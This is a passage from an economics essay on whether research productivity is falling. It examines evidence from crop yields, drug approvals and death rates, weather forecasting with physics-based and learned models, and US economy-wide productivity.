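Fertiliser matters more. Farmers' growing use of nitrogen from the 1950s raised yields even where neither seeds nor crop protection had improved. If that boost was largest around 1969, some of the early growth credited to research came from fertiliser, and the later fall in research productivity looks too steep. Boussios suggests that some farmers may now be getting similar yields with fewer inputs. If so, yield per acre doesn't capture that progress, which would also exaggerate the fall.

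How quickly farmers adopt new methods has a similar effect. An improved seed may raise one farm's yield at once, but the national average rises gradually as more farmers switch, then levels off once they have all switched. Part of the growth around 1969 probably came from farmers adopting older inventions.

If fertiliser and late adoption together had produced half of all yield growth in 1969 and none in 2009, research productivity on the broad count would have fallen sixfold for corn instead of twelvefold, about threefold for soybeans and about twofold for wheat. These assumptions are deliberately severe, and research productivity still declines for three of the four crops.

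Some research only keeps yields from falling. Insects, weeds and plant diseases evolve to overcome the defences that breeders and chemists develop, so researchers must keep replacing those defences. A wheat variety that resists a new disease may take years to develop without changing the average yield. Genetically modified traits in corn partly serve the same purpose. According to Nielsen, they protect the plant's existing yield potential and can reduce pesticide use, but do not raise that potential beyond the normal gains from breeding.

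A measure that gives no credit for maintenance research understates how inventive researchers are. Maintenance still belongs in the total research needed to keep yields growing, because yields would fall without it.

### The dispute over wheat breeding

In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, the agricultural economists Julian Alston and Philip Pardey (2022) argue that the claim that research productivity is falling relies on a poor model of how research works. They object that Bloom and colleagues divide growth by research done at about the same time, although a new crop variety takes years or decades to develop and spread. They also object that the model lets every discovery raise productivity permanently, whereas in farming, old varieties lose their resistance to disease and better ones replace them.

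American farmers grew 33 named varieties of wheat in 1919 and 186 in 2019. Breeders introduced about eight new varieties a year in the mid-1950s and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. Since 1970 the number of scientists breeding wheat has fluctuated around 200, so each scientist now produces several times as many varieties. On this measure, the productivity of wheat research has not fallen for 20 to 30 years and may have risen.

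However, a count of varieties does not measure yield. The number of new varieties a year rose almost ninefold, but wheat yields kept rising by about 0.4 bushels a year. Some of the extra varieties suit particular local conditions, and others replace varieties that pests have adapted to. A 1970 law that gave breeders patent-like rights may also have encouraged them to release more. Alston and Pardey accept that wheat yields grew only linearly and that research has grown considerably faster than productivity, but they dispute the conclusion that new ideas are harder to find. The wheat data support them on this point, but do not show that yields can keep growing at a constant percentage without more research than before.

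Allowing for time lags does not fix the yield-based measure either. A lag changes the result only if the growth rate of research changes, because under steady growth it moves both ends of the comparison back equally. For wheat, Alston and Pardey estimate a "stock of knowledge", which adds up past research spending and gives each year a weight that rises and then falls with age. This stock grew nearly fivefold, from about $22 million in 1970 to $106 million in 2017, while annual spending rose from under $100 million to around $135 million. By their preferred measure, the research behind each year's wheat crop therefore grew much faster than current spending, while the annual gain in yield hardly changed.

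### When public research spending stopped growing

The two models also predict different outcomes when research stops growing. In Bloom and colleagues' equation, progress slows but continues. In the critics' model, knowledge wears out, so a fixed amount of research eventually only replaces what is lost, and growth falls to zero.

Nelson and Fuglie (2022) report in *Investment in U.S. Public Agricultural Research and Development Has Fallen* that US public spending on agricultural research peaked at $7.64 billion in 2002 and fell to $5.16 billion in 2019, roughly its 1970 level. Both figures are in 2019 dollars, adjusted for the rising cost of research. Spending was still 32% below the peak in 2023, according to an American Enterprise Institute study described in SAN's *The hidden cost of dwindling agricultural research*.

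Growth in American agriculture's total factor productivity has also slowed, from about 2.1% a year between the end of the Second World War and 1990 to about 1.2% a year over the next two decades. According to *The Case for More Ag Research* (Lehner, 2026), economists at Iowa State University cite USDA data in which productivity fell by 6% between 2009 and 2019.

The cuts to research spending after 2002 are unlikely to have caused the slowdown in farm productivity, because research takes decades to have its full effect. Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues fitted a model in which public research contributes to productivity for up to 50 years, and the data fitted best when the effect peaked around the thirtieth year. In this model, the productivity slowdown comes from a slowdown in research spending that began in the 1970s, and most of the damage from the stagnation and cuts since 2000 is still to come.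 A spending cut in 2003 would have its largest effect in about 2033.

In this model, a 1% rise in productivity requires about a 2% rise in the stock of knowledge. Public research spending grew by 0.5% a year between 1970 and 2020. If it continued to grow at that pace, productivity growth would eventually settle at about 0.25% a year, a small fraction of the post-war rate.

The estimate is uncertain because productivity and the stock of knowledge both rose for most of the century, and two rising series can appear related even if neither causes the other. Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues use economic theory to argue that the link is causal. When they allow for a separate trend over time, the estimated effect of research shrinks, in line with earlier studies, which estimated that a 1% increase in knowledge raises productivity by around 0.3%. If research is less effective, spending would have to grow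 even faster to produce the same progress.

Private research complicates the test further, because total spending kept growing after public spending stopped growing. USDA Economic Research Service's *U.S. Agricultural R&D in an Era of Falling Public Funding* reports that private food and agricultural research rose by 64% after inflation between 2008 and 2013, while public research fell by about 20%. The two had been similar in size, so the total rose by roughly a fifth. Plastina and Townsend, in *World Spending on Agricultural Research and Development*, consider the USDA's tone on the public cuts alarmist. Lehner reports the opposing view of Philip Pardey and Vincent Smith, who wrote the American Enterprise Institute study. They argue that companies build on basic research that only the public sector will fund, and that a shrinking share of all agricultural research aims to raise farm productivity.

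If Pardey and Smith are right, current public research spending may barely cover the work needed to maintain yields. A warming climate adds to that work. Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues estimate that public research spending would have to grow by 5.2 to 7.8% a year from 2021 to 2050 to offset climate change's effect on farm productivity, a pace comparable to the increases after the two world wars. That would only keep productivity from falling, and raising it would require more spending.

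## New drugs and falling death rates

Medical research has also grown faster than its results, but the results are harder to measure than crop yields or transistor counts. Bloom and colleagues measured them by the number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year and by the years of life people gain as fewer of them die of a given disease. Research productivity fell on both measures, though how much it fell depends heavily on what counts as research.

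### Approvals per researcher

A company needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a drug in the United States. The agency calls a drug a new molecular entity if it has never approved the active substance before. The number of new molecular entities approved each year showed little trend between 1970 and 2015, although 2014 and 2015 were among the years with the most approvals. Bloom and colleagues estimated research effort by dividing the research spending that drug companies report to their American trade association by the wages of skilled workers.

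Research effort rose ninefold. Research productivity, measured as approvals per effective researcher, fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered to a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014. These figures imply that the approval rate in 2014 was about 1.8 times the 1970 rate.

Bloom and colleagues measured progress in chips and crops as a percentage growth rate, but for drugs they counted new approvals. A steady number of new drugs is a shrinking percentage of all the drugs doctors already have, so a growth rate would have shown a steeper fall in research productivity.

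The spending figures probably understate the rise in effort too. They leave out research that foreign companies do abroad and research by firms outside the trade association. Large companies now get many of their drugs from outside sources. Deloitte's annual study of 20 large drug companies, *Navigating the GLP-1 boom*, found that such drugs made up 61% of their late-stage projects in 2025.

Adjusting the wage series has the opposite effect. In *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) repeated the calculation assuming that pay for a given level of skill rose one percentage point a year faster than graduate pay. Research productivity in drugs then fell by 2.5% a year instead of 3.5%, or threefold instead of fivefold over 45 years.

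### Eroom's law

The fall is larger over a longer period. In 2012 the drug industry analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, after inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving roughly every nine years. They named this trend Eroom's law. Part of the fall comes from adjusting for prices rather than wages. If skilled pay rose 1% a year faster than prices, new drugs per effective researcher fell about 55-fold.

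Over the same decades, drug research became less productive even though many of its tools became far cheaper or more powerful. Scannell points out in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that DNA sequencing improved faster than computer chips. Machines also began testing huge numbers of compounds automatically.

The 2012 paper proposed four causes, the best known of which is competition from older drugs. When a patent expires, other firms sell generic copies, often at about 10% of the original price. A new blood-pressure pill then has to be better than an effective older one that costs very little. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. As in Samuel Kortum's model of research, each success makes the next one harder.

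Regulation is another cause. Since 1962 American law has required companies to prove that a drug is both safe and effective, and regulators have tended to tighten rules after each scandal and seldom loosen them. Doctors in the 1950s and 1960s experimented on patients in ways that would horrify people today, and Scannell thinks this may have been extremely productive.

The remaining causes are that companies hired and spent freely in good years and relied too heavily on testing compounds by the hundred thousand. Scannell later argued that the number of compounds tested matters less than how accurately the cells or animals used in the tests stand in for patients.

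Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 compounds and picks the one with the best score. The scores and the compounds' true effects in patients both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5. On average, the chosen compound's true effect will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. Testing 100,000 compounds raises that to only about 2.2. If the correlation also drops from 0.5 to 0.37, the chosen compound will on average be no better than the one picked from 1,000.

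Scannell thinks such a drop has happened. Animal tests for bacterial infections predicted very well what would work in people, so they yielded good drugs. Those drugs are now cheap generics, which leaves companies little reason to look for more. Research has moved to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, which have poor laboratory tests.

How far Eroom's law supports the claim that ideas get harder to find depends on the mix of these causes. Competition from generics and the move to harder diseases are ordinary diminishing returns, because past success makes the next success harder. Stricter rules raise the cost of a drug even if the science is as easy as before, and companies could cut wasteful spending. Bloom and colleagues cite other economists who suggest that rival firms also waste money by increasingly repeating one another's failed projects. Nobody has convincingly divided the hundredfold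 fall between these causes, so it is an upper limit on how much harder drug discovery became.

Drug companies could keep raising their research budgets because profits grew. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its research spending. By the early 2020s it spent more on research than it earned in profit, and its returns had been falling since about 2000.

### The recovery since 2010

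The decline stopped around 2010. The FDA had approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year for decades, and the number has roughly doubled since. The Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* reports 60% more approvals between 2010 and 2019 than in the decade before, with a peak of 59 in 2018. SCI's *The FDA approved these 46 new drugs in 2025* gives yearly totals of 50, 37, 55, 50 and 46 for 2021 to 2025. Laafon's *FDA New Drug List 2026* lists 57 approvals by 24 November 2026, more than in any full year since 2018.

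Genetics explains part of the recovery. If a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can identify the patients and build a laboratory test that predicts fairly well what will help them. Most such diseases are rare. According to RTTNews' *Novel Drugs Approved By The FDA In 2025*, 23 of that year's 46 new drugs were for rare diseases. Scannell notes that as approvals rose, the number of patients eligible for each new drug fell.

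A count of approvals does not show this change. FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) includes both Zycubo, for a very rare inherited disorder of copper metabolism called Menkes disease, and Foundayo, for adults with obesity, and each counts as one approval. A breakthrough and a slight improvement also count equally, and most new drugs are slight improvements. If the typical new drug now helps fewer people, the recovery in approvals overstates the recovery in what research achieves. The number of patients alone would understate what research achieves, because a drug for a rare and previously untreatable disease can do a great deal for each patient.

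Costs have kept rising. Deloitte estimates that the 20 companies it studied spent an average of $2.67 billion per drug in 2025, including the cost of failures. That was up 20% from $2.23 billion in 2024 and the highest figure since at least 2013. Seventeen of the 20 raised their research spending, while the number of late-stage projects fell by 4.6%. Approvals averaged about 48 a year from 2021 to 2025, with no upward trend. Research productivity therefore probably fell again in those years, though 2026 may be better.

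The cost of developing a new drug is much less certain than the direction of its trend. FREOPP's *Price Hikes By Large Drug Companies Fail to Drive Medical Innovation* compares two well-known studies that estimate the cost at $985 million and $2.9 billion. The lower estimate is based mostly on small firms. Following one series over time is safer than comparing figures from different series.

The forecast return on this research now also depends on a few products. Deloitte puts it at 7.0% a year for 2025, up from 1.2% in 2022. Without the new class of obesity and diabetes drugs it would be 2.9%, less than American government bonds paid that year. A return that low would give companies little reason to keep expanding research unless another large market appears.

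### Years of life saved

Bloom and colleagues also tried to measure progress in keeping people alive, which is the purpose of medical research. They separately estimated how many years of life people gained from falling death rates for all cancers together, breast cancer alone, and heart disease.

Suppose that each year a person runs a risk d of dying from the disease and a risk e of dying from anything else, and that neither risk changes with age. Life expectancy is then 1 / (d + e). A small fall in d raises it by the product of three terms:

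years of life saved per person = share of deaths due to the disease × years lost by someone who dies of it × percentage fall in its death rate

Real risks rise with age, but demographers have shown that nearly the same formula still holds. If cancer causes 20% of deaths, each person who dies of it loses 15 years of life, and the cancer death rate falls by 2%, the gain is 0.2 × 15 × 0.02 = 0.06 years per person, or 60 years per 1,000 people. Bloom and colleagues found about that gain for all cancers in the 2000s, down from a peak of over 100 years per 1,000 people around 1990.

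The death rate used for cancer is the share of patients aged 50 and over who die within five years of diagnosis. The rate used for heart disease counts deaths among all people aged 55 to 64, because much of the progress came from fewer people developing the disease.

Factors other than research also affect both death rates. Finding a tumour two years earlier adds two years to survival after diagnosis, even if the patient dies on the same day they would have otherwise. Breast X-rays became common in the 1980s and a blood test for prostate cancer around 1990, so earlier diagnosis may explain part of the peak in years saved.

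WIPO's *The Global Innovation Index 2019* (2019), from the UN's intellectual property agency, reports that American deaths from heart disease have fallen by about two-thirds since 1950, and that much of the decline came from less smoking, better diets and other prevention. Research uncovered the dangers of smoking, but this took only a handful of studies of smokers and non-smokers, and the benefits arrived over decades as people quit.

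### What counts as medical research

Few long records show how much money went into research on each disease. Bloom and colleagues instead counted papers in PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, whose staff label each paper by subject. Their broad count includes every paper on a disease, while their narrow count includes only those classed as clinical trials, which test treatments on people. Other economists often treat papers as a product of research, but Bloom and colleagues use them to estimate the work that went into it.

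The table covers 1975 to 2006 for the cancers and 1968 to 2011 for heart disease. The last column, calculated from the others, compares the years of life saved annually at the end of the period with the number saved annually at the start.

| Disease | Rise in papers | Fall in research productivity, all papers | Rise in trials | Fall in research productivity, trials only | Years of life saved, end relative to start |
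|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14-fold | 4.8-fold | 2.9 times |
| Breast cancer | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16-fold | 23-fold | 0.7 times |
| Heart disease | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24-fold | 25-fold | 1.0 times |

For all cancers, research productivity measured per paper barely declined. It fell 0.6% a year, a rate at which it would take over a century to halve. Measured per trial, it fell nearly fivefold. Both measures use the same gains in survival, so they differ only because the number of trials grew by a factor four times as large as the number of papers did. For heart disease, both measures show a large decline, but one decline is five times as large as the other.

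Trials became more common partly because regulators and medical journals began to require them. In the late 1960s, doctors often adopted a treatment based on reports from a few hospitals. A later researcher with the same idea had to run a trial, so the number of trials grew faster than the amount of research. The count of all papers is too broad, because it includes laboratory work, reviews and brief reports, and counts a trial with 10,000 patients the same as a two-page letter.

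Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024) argue in *Medical Research as a Productivity Indicator* that the trial counts are also wrong. A keyword search picks up papers that only discuss trials, such as reviews that pool the results of earlier trials, and such papers have become more common. They trained a language model to recognise papers that report a trial's own results and ran it on PubMed. It found about 150,000 from 2010 to 2022, and wrongly included or missed fewer than 5%.

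The number of trials hardly changed over those years, and neither did their quality, as judged by measures such as citation counts. The number of other medical papers nearly doubled, largely because of growth in China and a surge of reviews. Durvasula and colleagues conclude that the recent evidence does not support a fall in medical research productivity.

Their period barely overlaps with that of Bloom and colleagues, whose cancer figures end in 2006 and heart disease figures in 2011. The same error probably affected earlier years, but it would have to be enormous to explain the whole fall in research productivity for heart disease. If half the papers counted as trials in 2011 were not trials, and all those counted in 1968 were, productivity would still have fallen nearly 13-fold. For all cancers, the fall would shrink to 2.4-fold, which the other problems with the data could explain.

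Research effort may have grown even though the number of trials held steady. Drug companies spent more over the same period, so each trial probably cost more. If trials cost more because they enrol more patients and measure more outcomes, each one involves more research, and counting trials understates effort. If they cost more because of paperwork, the count is a better measure. Durvasula and colleagues had no reliable data on trial costs, so they do not settle this.

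### When cancer research became more productive

Research productivity in cancer rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, as years of life saved grew faster than the number of trials, and then fell. Each published trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 Americans in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Productivity fell 4.8-fold over the whole period, so the 1975 figure must have been between five and six years.

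The starting date therefore changes the result considerably. From 1985 to 2006, research productivity fell seven- or eightfold, or nearly 10% a year, about twice the rate for the whole period. An analyst using the same data in 1985 would have concluded that ideas were getting easier to find. Research productivity for breast cancer also reversed, falling from about 16 years per trial in the mid-1980s to less than one in 2006.

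Bloom and colleagues suggest that, in some fields, ideas may become easier to find before they become harder. One early success can open several new lines of research, for instance when a drug that works against one cancer turns out to work against others. Earlier diagnosis may also explain part of the rise in measured research productivity. An idea production function with a positive β cannot produce such a rise, whatever its cause, so a β that fits one period of a field's history may not fit the next.

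### A straight line from rising effort

American life expectancy at birth rose by about 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century and by a steady 1.8 years per decade from 1950. Life expectancy at 65 has risen by about 0.9 years per decade since 1950. An older and steadier series, female life expectancy in whichever country has the highest at the time, has risen by about 2.4 years per decade since 1840.

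Medical research grew exponentially during the later part of this record, so each extra year of life came with a larger increase in research than the one before. Many AI test scores rise with computing power in the same way.

American life expectancy has barely risen since, from 78.7 years in 2010 to about 79 in 2024. The old trend would have taken it past 81. Drug overdoses rose, Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, and deaths from heart disease fell more slowly than before. Medical research had little influence over the overdoses, so the stall is a poor measure of the productivity of that research, but it does show that even a trend this long can break for reasons outside the research.

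The linear rise in life expectancy is also weaker evidence of slowing progress than it seems, because it reflects an exponential fall in death rates. Among adults, the risk of dying doubles with roughly every eight years of age. If death rates halved at every age, a 68-year-old would face the risk that a 60-year-old faced before, and life expectancy would rise by about eight years. A gain of 1.8 years per decade therefore means that death rates halve about every 44 years, or fall by 1.6% a year.

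Research effort in drugs rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, a little over three doublings, while the long-run trend in life expectancy implies that death rates fell by about half. As a rough estimate, each doubling of research went with about 0.3 of a halving in death rates. This is similar to the figure for corn yields and far below the figure for chips, where transistor count doubled five times for each doubling of research. The estimate credits drug research with the whole improvement in death rates. If less smoking, safer roads and higher incomes account for half of it, the figure is about 0.15.

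## Weather forecasting, chess and other fields driven by computing power

For chips, crops and medicine, economists counted research as the input. In some other fields, as in AI, the input that multiplied was computing power. Weather forecasting has the longest record among these fields. Forecasters have made steady gains since the 1970s by using exponentially more computing power, and cheaper chips made nearly all of that increase possible.

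### Five fields compared

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) estimates how much computing power systems used over the years in chess, Go, weather prediction, oil exploration and protein folding, which means predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. It compares these estimates with a measure of results in each field. For chess and Go, the measure is the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength calculated from wins and losses. The others are the error in temperature forecasts for weather, the success of BP's drilling for oil, and the accuracy of predicted shapes for proteins.

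Computing power grew 38% to 145% a year, depending on the field, and statistically explained 49% to 94% of the improvement in results. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a roughly constant gain, about 242 Elo points in chess and a third of a degree Fahrenheit off the error of a three-day temperature forecast. Economists usually assume a power law instead, in which multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by a fixed factor.

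The evidence is more limited for some fields, since the protein result is based on five data points and the oil result on a single company. The percentages may also overstate computing power's contribution, because programmers improved their methods during the same years.

The finding that results rose only linearly depends partly on the scale, at least in chess. On the Elo scale, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score ten points for every one the opponent scores. Ten times more computing power adds 242 points, which multiplies a program's expected scoring ratio by about four, so the ratio follows a power law. The weather result is harder to attribute to the choice of scale, because a degree of error has a meaning outside the test.

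### A day per decade

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid. It calculates how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture will change at each point over a few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the day of the forecast. Halving the horizontal distance between grid points quadruples the number of points and requires time steps half as long, so it takes about eight times as much computing.

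Forecasts for three to ten days ahead improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005, according to Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*. Their measure compares forecast and actual pressure patterns about five kilometres up, and they count a forecast as useful if the correlation is above 60%. When European governments set up the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) in the 1970s, useful ten-day forecasts were a distant hope. They were achieved in February 2010, according to *Weather and Climate Forecasting*, a history from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency.

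The table shows the speeds ECMWF's supercomputers reached while running its own forecasting programs. The figures up to 2012 come from Hawkins and Weger's *Supercomputing at ECMWF* (2015), and the last comes from ECMWF's *The critical role of high-performance computing in medium-range weather forecasting*.

| Year | Computer | Billion calculations per second | Rise since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
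| 1978 | Cray-1A | 0.05 | |
| 1996 | Last of the early Crays | 6 | 120-fold |
| 2002 | Fujitsu VPP5000 | 400 | 67-fold |
| 2012 | IBM POWER7 | 70,000 | 175-fold |
| 2022 | Atos BullSequana | 1,400,000 | 20-fold |

Computing speed rose 28 million-fold in 44 years, or about 48% a year, a tenfold increase every six years. Bauer and colleagues give a slightly faster pace for the field, tenfold every five years since the 1980s. At these rates, each extra day of useful forecast came with 50 to 100 times as much computing power.

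Much of the increase in computing power went to a finer grid. ECMWF's first model in 1979 had grid points about 200 kilometres apart, and the current one has them 9 kilometres apart. By the rule that halving the spacing takes eight times as much computing, that change alone needs about 10,000 times as much. The remaining factor of nearly 3,000 went to more layers of atmosphere, more physical processes, more observations, and ensembles, which are sets of about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. The spread between these forecasts shows how uncertain the forecast is.

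Each extra day is so expensive because the atmosphere is chaotic. Small errors in the starting conditions grow as the forecast runs. Suppose they double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches a certain size:

useful range in days = 2 × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error)

Halving the starting error then adds two days to the forecast range, whether that range was five days or ten. A steady gain in days therefore requires the error to keep shrinking by a constant percentage, as death rates must for a steady gain in life expectancy. The formula overestimates the gain at long range, because errors in small weather features grow much faster than errors in large ones. Bauer and colleagues put the limit for reliable forecasts of severe weather at one to two weeks.

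In *Pushing the complexity barrier*, the physicist Claudius Gros (2012) used scores from the German weather service to find that the error of one-day forecasts halved about every 10 years, while the error of seven-day forecasts would take about 40 years to halve. Assuming that weather services' computing power kept pace with Moore's law and doubled every 18 months, he estimated that accuracy rises with computing power raised to an exponent of 0.15 for one-day forecasts and about 0.04 for seven-day forecasts. Halving the error then takes about 100 times as much computing power at one day and about 100 million times as much at seven days. He left out improvements in models and observations, so computing power alone probably contributed even less.

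### Satellites and better starting conditions

Computing power was not the only thing that improved forecasts. In the early 1980s, forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which is mostly ocean and has few weather stations, were clearly worse than those for the north. By the early 2000s the gap had almost closed. The same global model, run on the same computers, produced both sets of forecasts, so extra computing power cannot by itself explain why the south caught up. Bauer and colleagues credit satellite data and a better way of using it.

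Every forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Forecasters make this estimate, called the analysis, by correcting a recent short forecast with new observations. Since 1997, ECMWF has used four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var), which searches for the starting state from which the model best matches all the observations over a 12-hour window, each at the time it was taken. Researchers needed more than ten years to develop 4D-Var.

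ECMWF now receives about 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available to its model after quality checks, according to *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026). Most come from around 90 satellite instruments.

Nobody has a clear way to separate the contributions of computers, satellites and methods to better forecasts. 4D-Var needs about 100 passes of the model over each 12-hour window, too many for the computers of the 1980s to finish in time for a daily forecast. A better model also makes it easier to detect faulty observations and use good ones. Computing power was necessary for most of the gains, but it would have achieved much less with the methods and observations of 1980.

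### How cheaper chips paid for the growth

Spending on computing grows only to the extent that demand for calculations rises faster than their price falls. ECMWF's demand grew 28 million-fold, and few organisations could have met even a thousandth of that increase by spending more.

Thompson and colleagues had no cost data for weather, but the prices of individual computers give a rough idea of the trend. A Cray-1 sold for about $8 million in the late 1970s (a little over $30 million in 2020 money). ECMWF's four-year contract for its current system was worth €80 million ($89 million), according to Muir (2020). The price of a generation of computers rose about threefold after inflation while its speed rose 28 million-fold, so the cost of a given amount of computing must have fallen about ten million-fold, or 30% a year. This is at the fast end of the 20 to 30% annual fall in the cost of a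 transistor, and rising clock speeds also lowered the cost of computing until about 2004.

Electricity use grew faster than the purchase price. Hawkins (2025), in *Past, present, and future of HPC at ECMWF*, reports that power consumption rose 32-fold between 1978 and 2025, from 140 kilowatts to 4.5 megawatts. ECMWF's history of its computers gives 288 kilowatts for the first Cray, which would make the rise 16-fold. By either figure, each unit of electricity now provides roughly a million times as much computing as in 1978.

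Weather services could therefore increase their computing power exponentially for four decades on budgets that a group of governments could easily afford. Progress continued despite the growing need for computing because another industry met most of the cost of supplying it. Thompson and colleagues found that in other fields spending rose much less than computing power but still grew by orders of magnitude over long periods. AI developers have also had to increase their spending many times over, because their use of computing has grown much faster than chips have become cheaper.

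Growth in computing power slowed in weather forecasting too in the 2010s. ECMWF's computing power rose 20-fold between 2012 and 2022, compared with 175-fold in the decade before. Bauer and colleagues expected future models to need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing and about ten times as much electricity, while a centre such as ECMWF could afford perhaps 20 megawatts. Hawkins projects that, if past trends continue, ECMWF's computers would draw between 120 and 400 megawatts by 2075.

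### A change of method

A learned weather model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its present state. It contains no equations of physics. For a ten-day forecast, the network runs 40 times, with each output becoming the next run's input. ECMWF's 2015 physics-based model needed 1,440 steps for the same forecast, each covering ten minutes of weather. Learned models began to rival physics-based ones in about 2022.

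On 25 February 2025 ECMWF began regularly running its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its physics model. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS was up to 20% better on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. An ensemble version followed on 1 July 2025.

Part of the learned model's energy saving comes from its coarser grid, with points 28 kilometres apart instead of 9. Halving the spacing takes about eight times as much computing, so a physics model would also need about 30 times less on the coarser grid. But it would be less accurate than the finer physics model, which the learned model beats on most measures.

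*Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports the learned model's first-year results. Its errors in medium-range forecasts were typically 5 to 15% smaller. Its rain and snow forecasts were about 10% better, equivalent to half a day to a full day of extra range, or five to ten years of progress at the old pace of a day per decade. Its main weakness was that it tended to underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones, though it placed them more accurately.

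The physics model has also continued to improve. An upgrade in November 2024 improved its upper-air ensemble scores more than any other single upgrade since 2011. The learned model's skill fell slightly in the year to October 2025, as did the skill of similar models elsewhere. One year is too short to show whether learned models will improve faster than a day per decade or have made a one-time jump.

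In an MIT interview reprinted by SciTechDaily in 2022 as *MIT's Neil Thompson on Computing Power and Innovation*, Thompson argued that the gains from Moore's law had been so large that in many fields other kinds of innovation would not make up for its end. Weather forecasting is at least a partial exception, because within three years a new method had cut the cost of a forecast by about as much as cheaper chips would have in two decades.

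Protein structure prediction also changed suddenly. In 2020 AlphaFold, a learned system from Google DeepMind, predicted many protein shapes with about the accuracy of laboratory experiments. Its training data included about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over roughly half a century. In both fields, the new methods drew on a large stock of results from older, more expensive methods.

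### What the learned models still need

Most learned weather models train on ERA5, as *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains. ERA5 is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by running its physics model and 4D-Var over decades of observations. It fills the gaps between measurements with physically consistent estimates, so the network learns from complete global weather states spaced a few hours apart. Counting only the computing used for a learned forecast leaves out the work of producing ERA5, which needed a good physics model and a great deal of computing.

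AIFS still depends on 4D-Var every day, because 4D-Var produces the analysis from which both AIFS and the physics model start their forecasts. Training also uses computing power, though not much by a weather centre's standards. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, an early model that beat ECMWF's physics model on most measures, in about four weeks on 32 AI chips.

ECMWF has not reduced its computing as a result. Its next supercomputer, due in 2027, will run both kinds of forecast and include capacity for training learned models, according to Hawkins. Learned forecasts need less computing, which has allowed new uses. *Forecast-in-a-Box* (Remete, 2026) describes a pilot project in which public institutions run AI forecasts on machines similar to desktop computers. ECMWF is also testing learned forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

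Researchers are trying to remove the dependence on physics models. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that learns directly from observations, without using reanalysis for training or a physics-based analysis as a starting point. It uses the latest 30 hours of measurements and can produce a forecast within minutes of new data arriving. It is still experimental and uses only some of the available observations. If it eventually matches AIFS, forecasts will no longer need the physics model, but they will still need satellites, weather stations and other instruments.

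## The whole economy, and whether ideas are really what got harder

Researchers can study chips, crops, drugs and weather forecasts because each has a long record of results. But fields with long records are mostly old, and an economy also grows by opening new fields. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated their calculation for the whole US economy.

### Twenty-three times the research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* measures progress by the average growth of total factor productivity in each decade. It measures research effort by dividing investment in "intellectual property products", taken from the national accounts, by the pay of skilled workers. Most of this investment is research and development, but it also covers the creation of software, music, books and films.

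Between the 1930s and the period from 2000 to 2014, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year. Productivity growth fell to a little over half its earlier rate, so research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. The technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2018) quotes the economists' summary that research productivity halves every 13 years. Research effort doubled only about every 16 years, too slowly to keep growth constant.

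Economists disagree about whether the recent slowdown in productivity growth will last, but the answer barely affects this result. If productivity had kept growing at its 1930s rate, research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold.

Research productivity fell about fivefold between the 1930s and the 1960s, and nearly fivefold again by the 1980s. It fell only 1.7-fold from the 1980s to the 2000s, despite a slight rise in the 1990s, when productivity growth briefly recovered.

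The estimated fall in research productivity depends on the wage series used. If pay for a given level of skill rose one percentage point a year faster than graduate pay, the fall was 4.1% a year, or roughly 20-fold over the whole period. American companies also use ideas from abroad, but Bloom and colleagues found that broader counts of researchers show an equal or larger fall. The number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has risen 3.4-fold since 1981.

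### Companies on the stock market

Bloom and colleagues also compared growth with research spending at publicly traded American companies. Research productivity fell at more than 85% of them and rose at the rest, and the average decline was about 10% a year.

That average depends heavily on how one measures a company's growth. Over three decades, using the faster-rising wage series, research productivity fell 13.5% a year when growth is measured by employment, 10.1% by sales, 8.2% by stock-market value and 3.4% by sales per worker. Sales per worker is the closest of these to productivity, and by that measure the decline was slightly slower than the 4.1% a year for the whole economy under the same wage assumption.

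The larger figures probably exaggerate how much harder research became. A company that survives for decades often grows fastest while it is small, and its percentage growth slows as it matures, even if its researchers are as inventive as ever. Intel's research record is misleading for the same reason.

### Growth from new products

A critic could accept every case study and still doubt that ideas are getting harder to find. Perhaps each technology runs into diminishing returns, but the economy keeps growing because inventors keep starting new ones. Electricity replaced steam power, for example, and the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and gene editing followed. Studies of single technologies would not show this effect.

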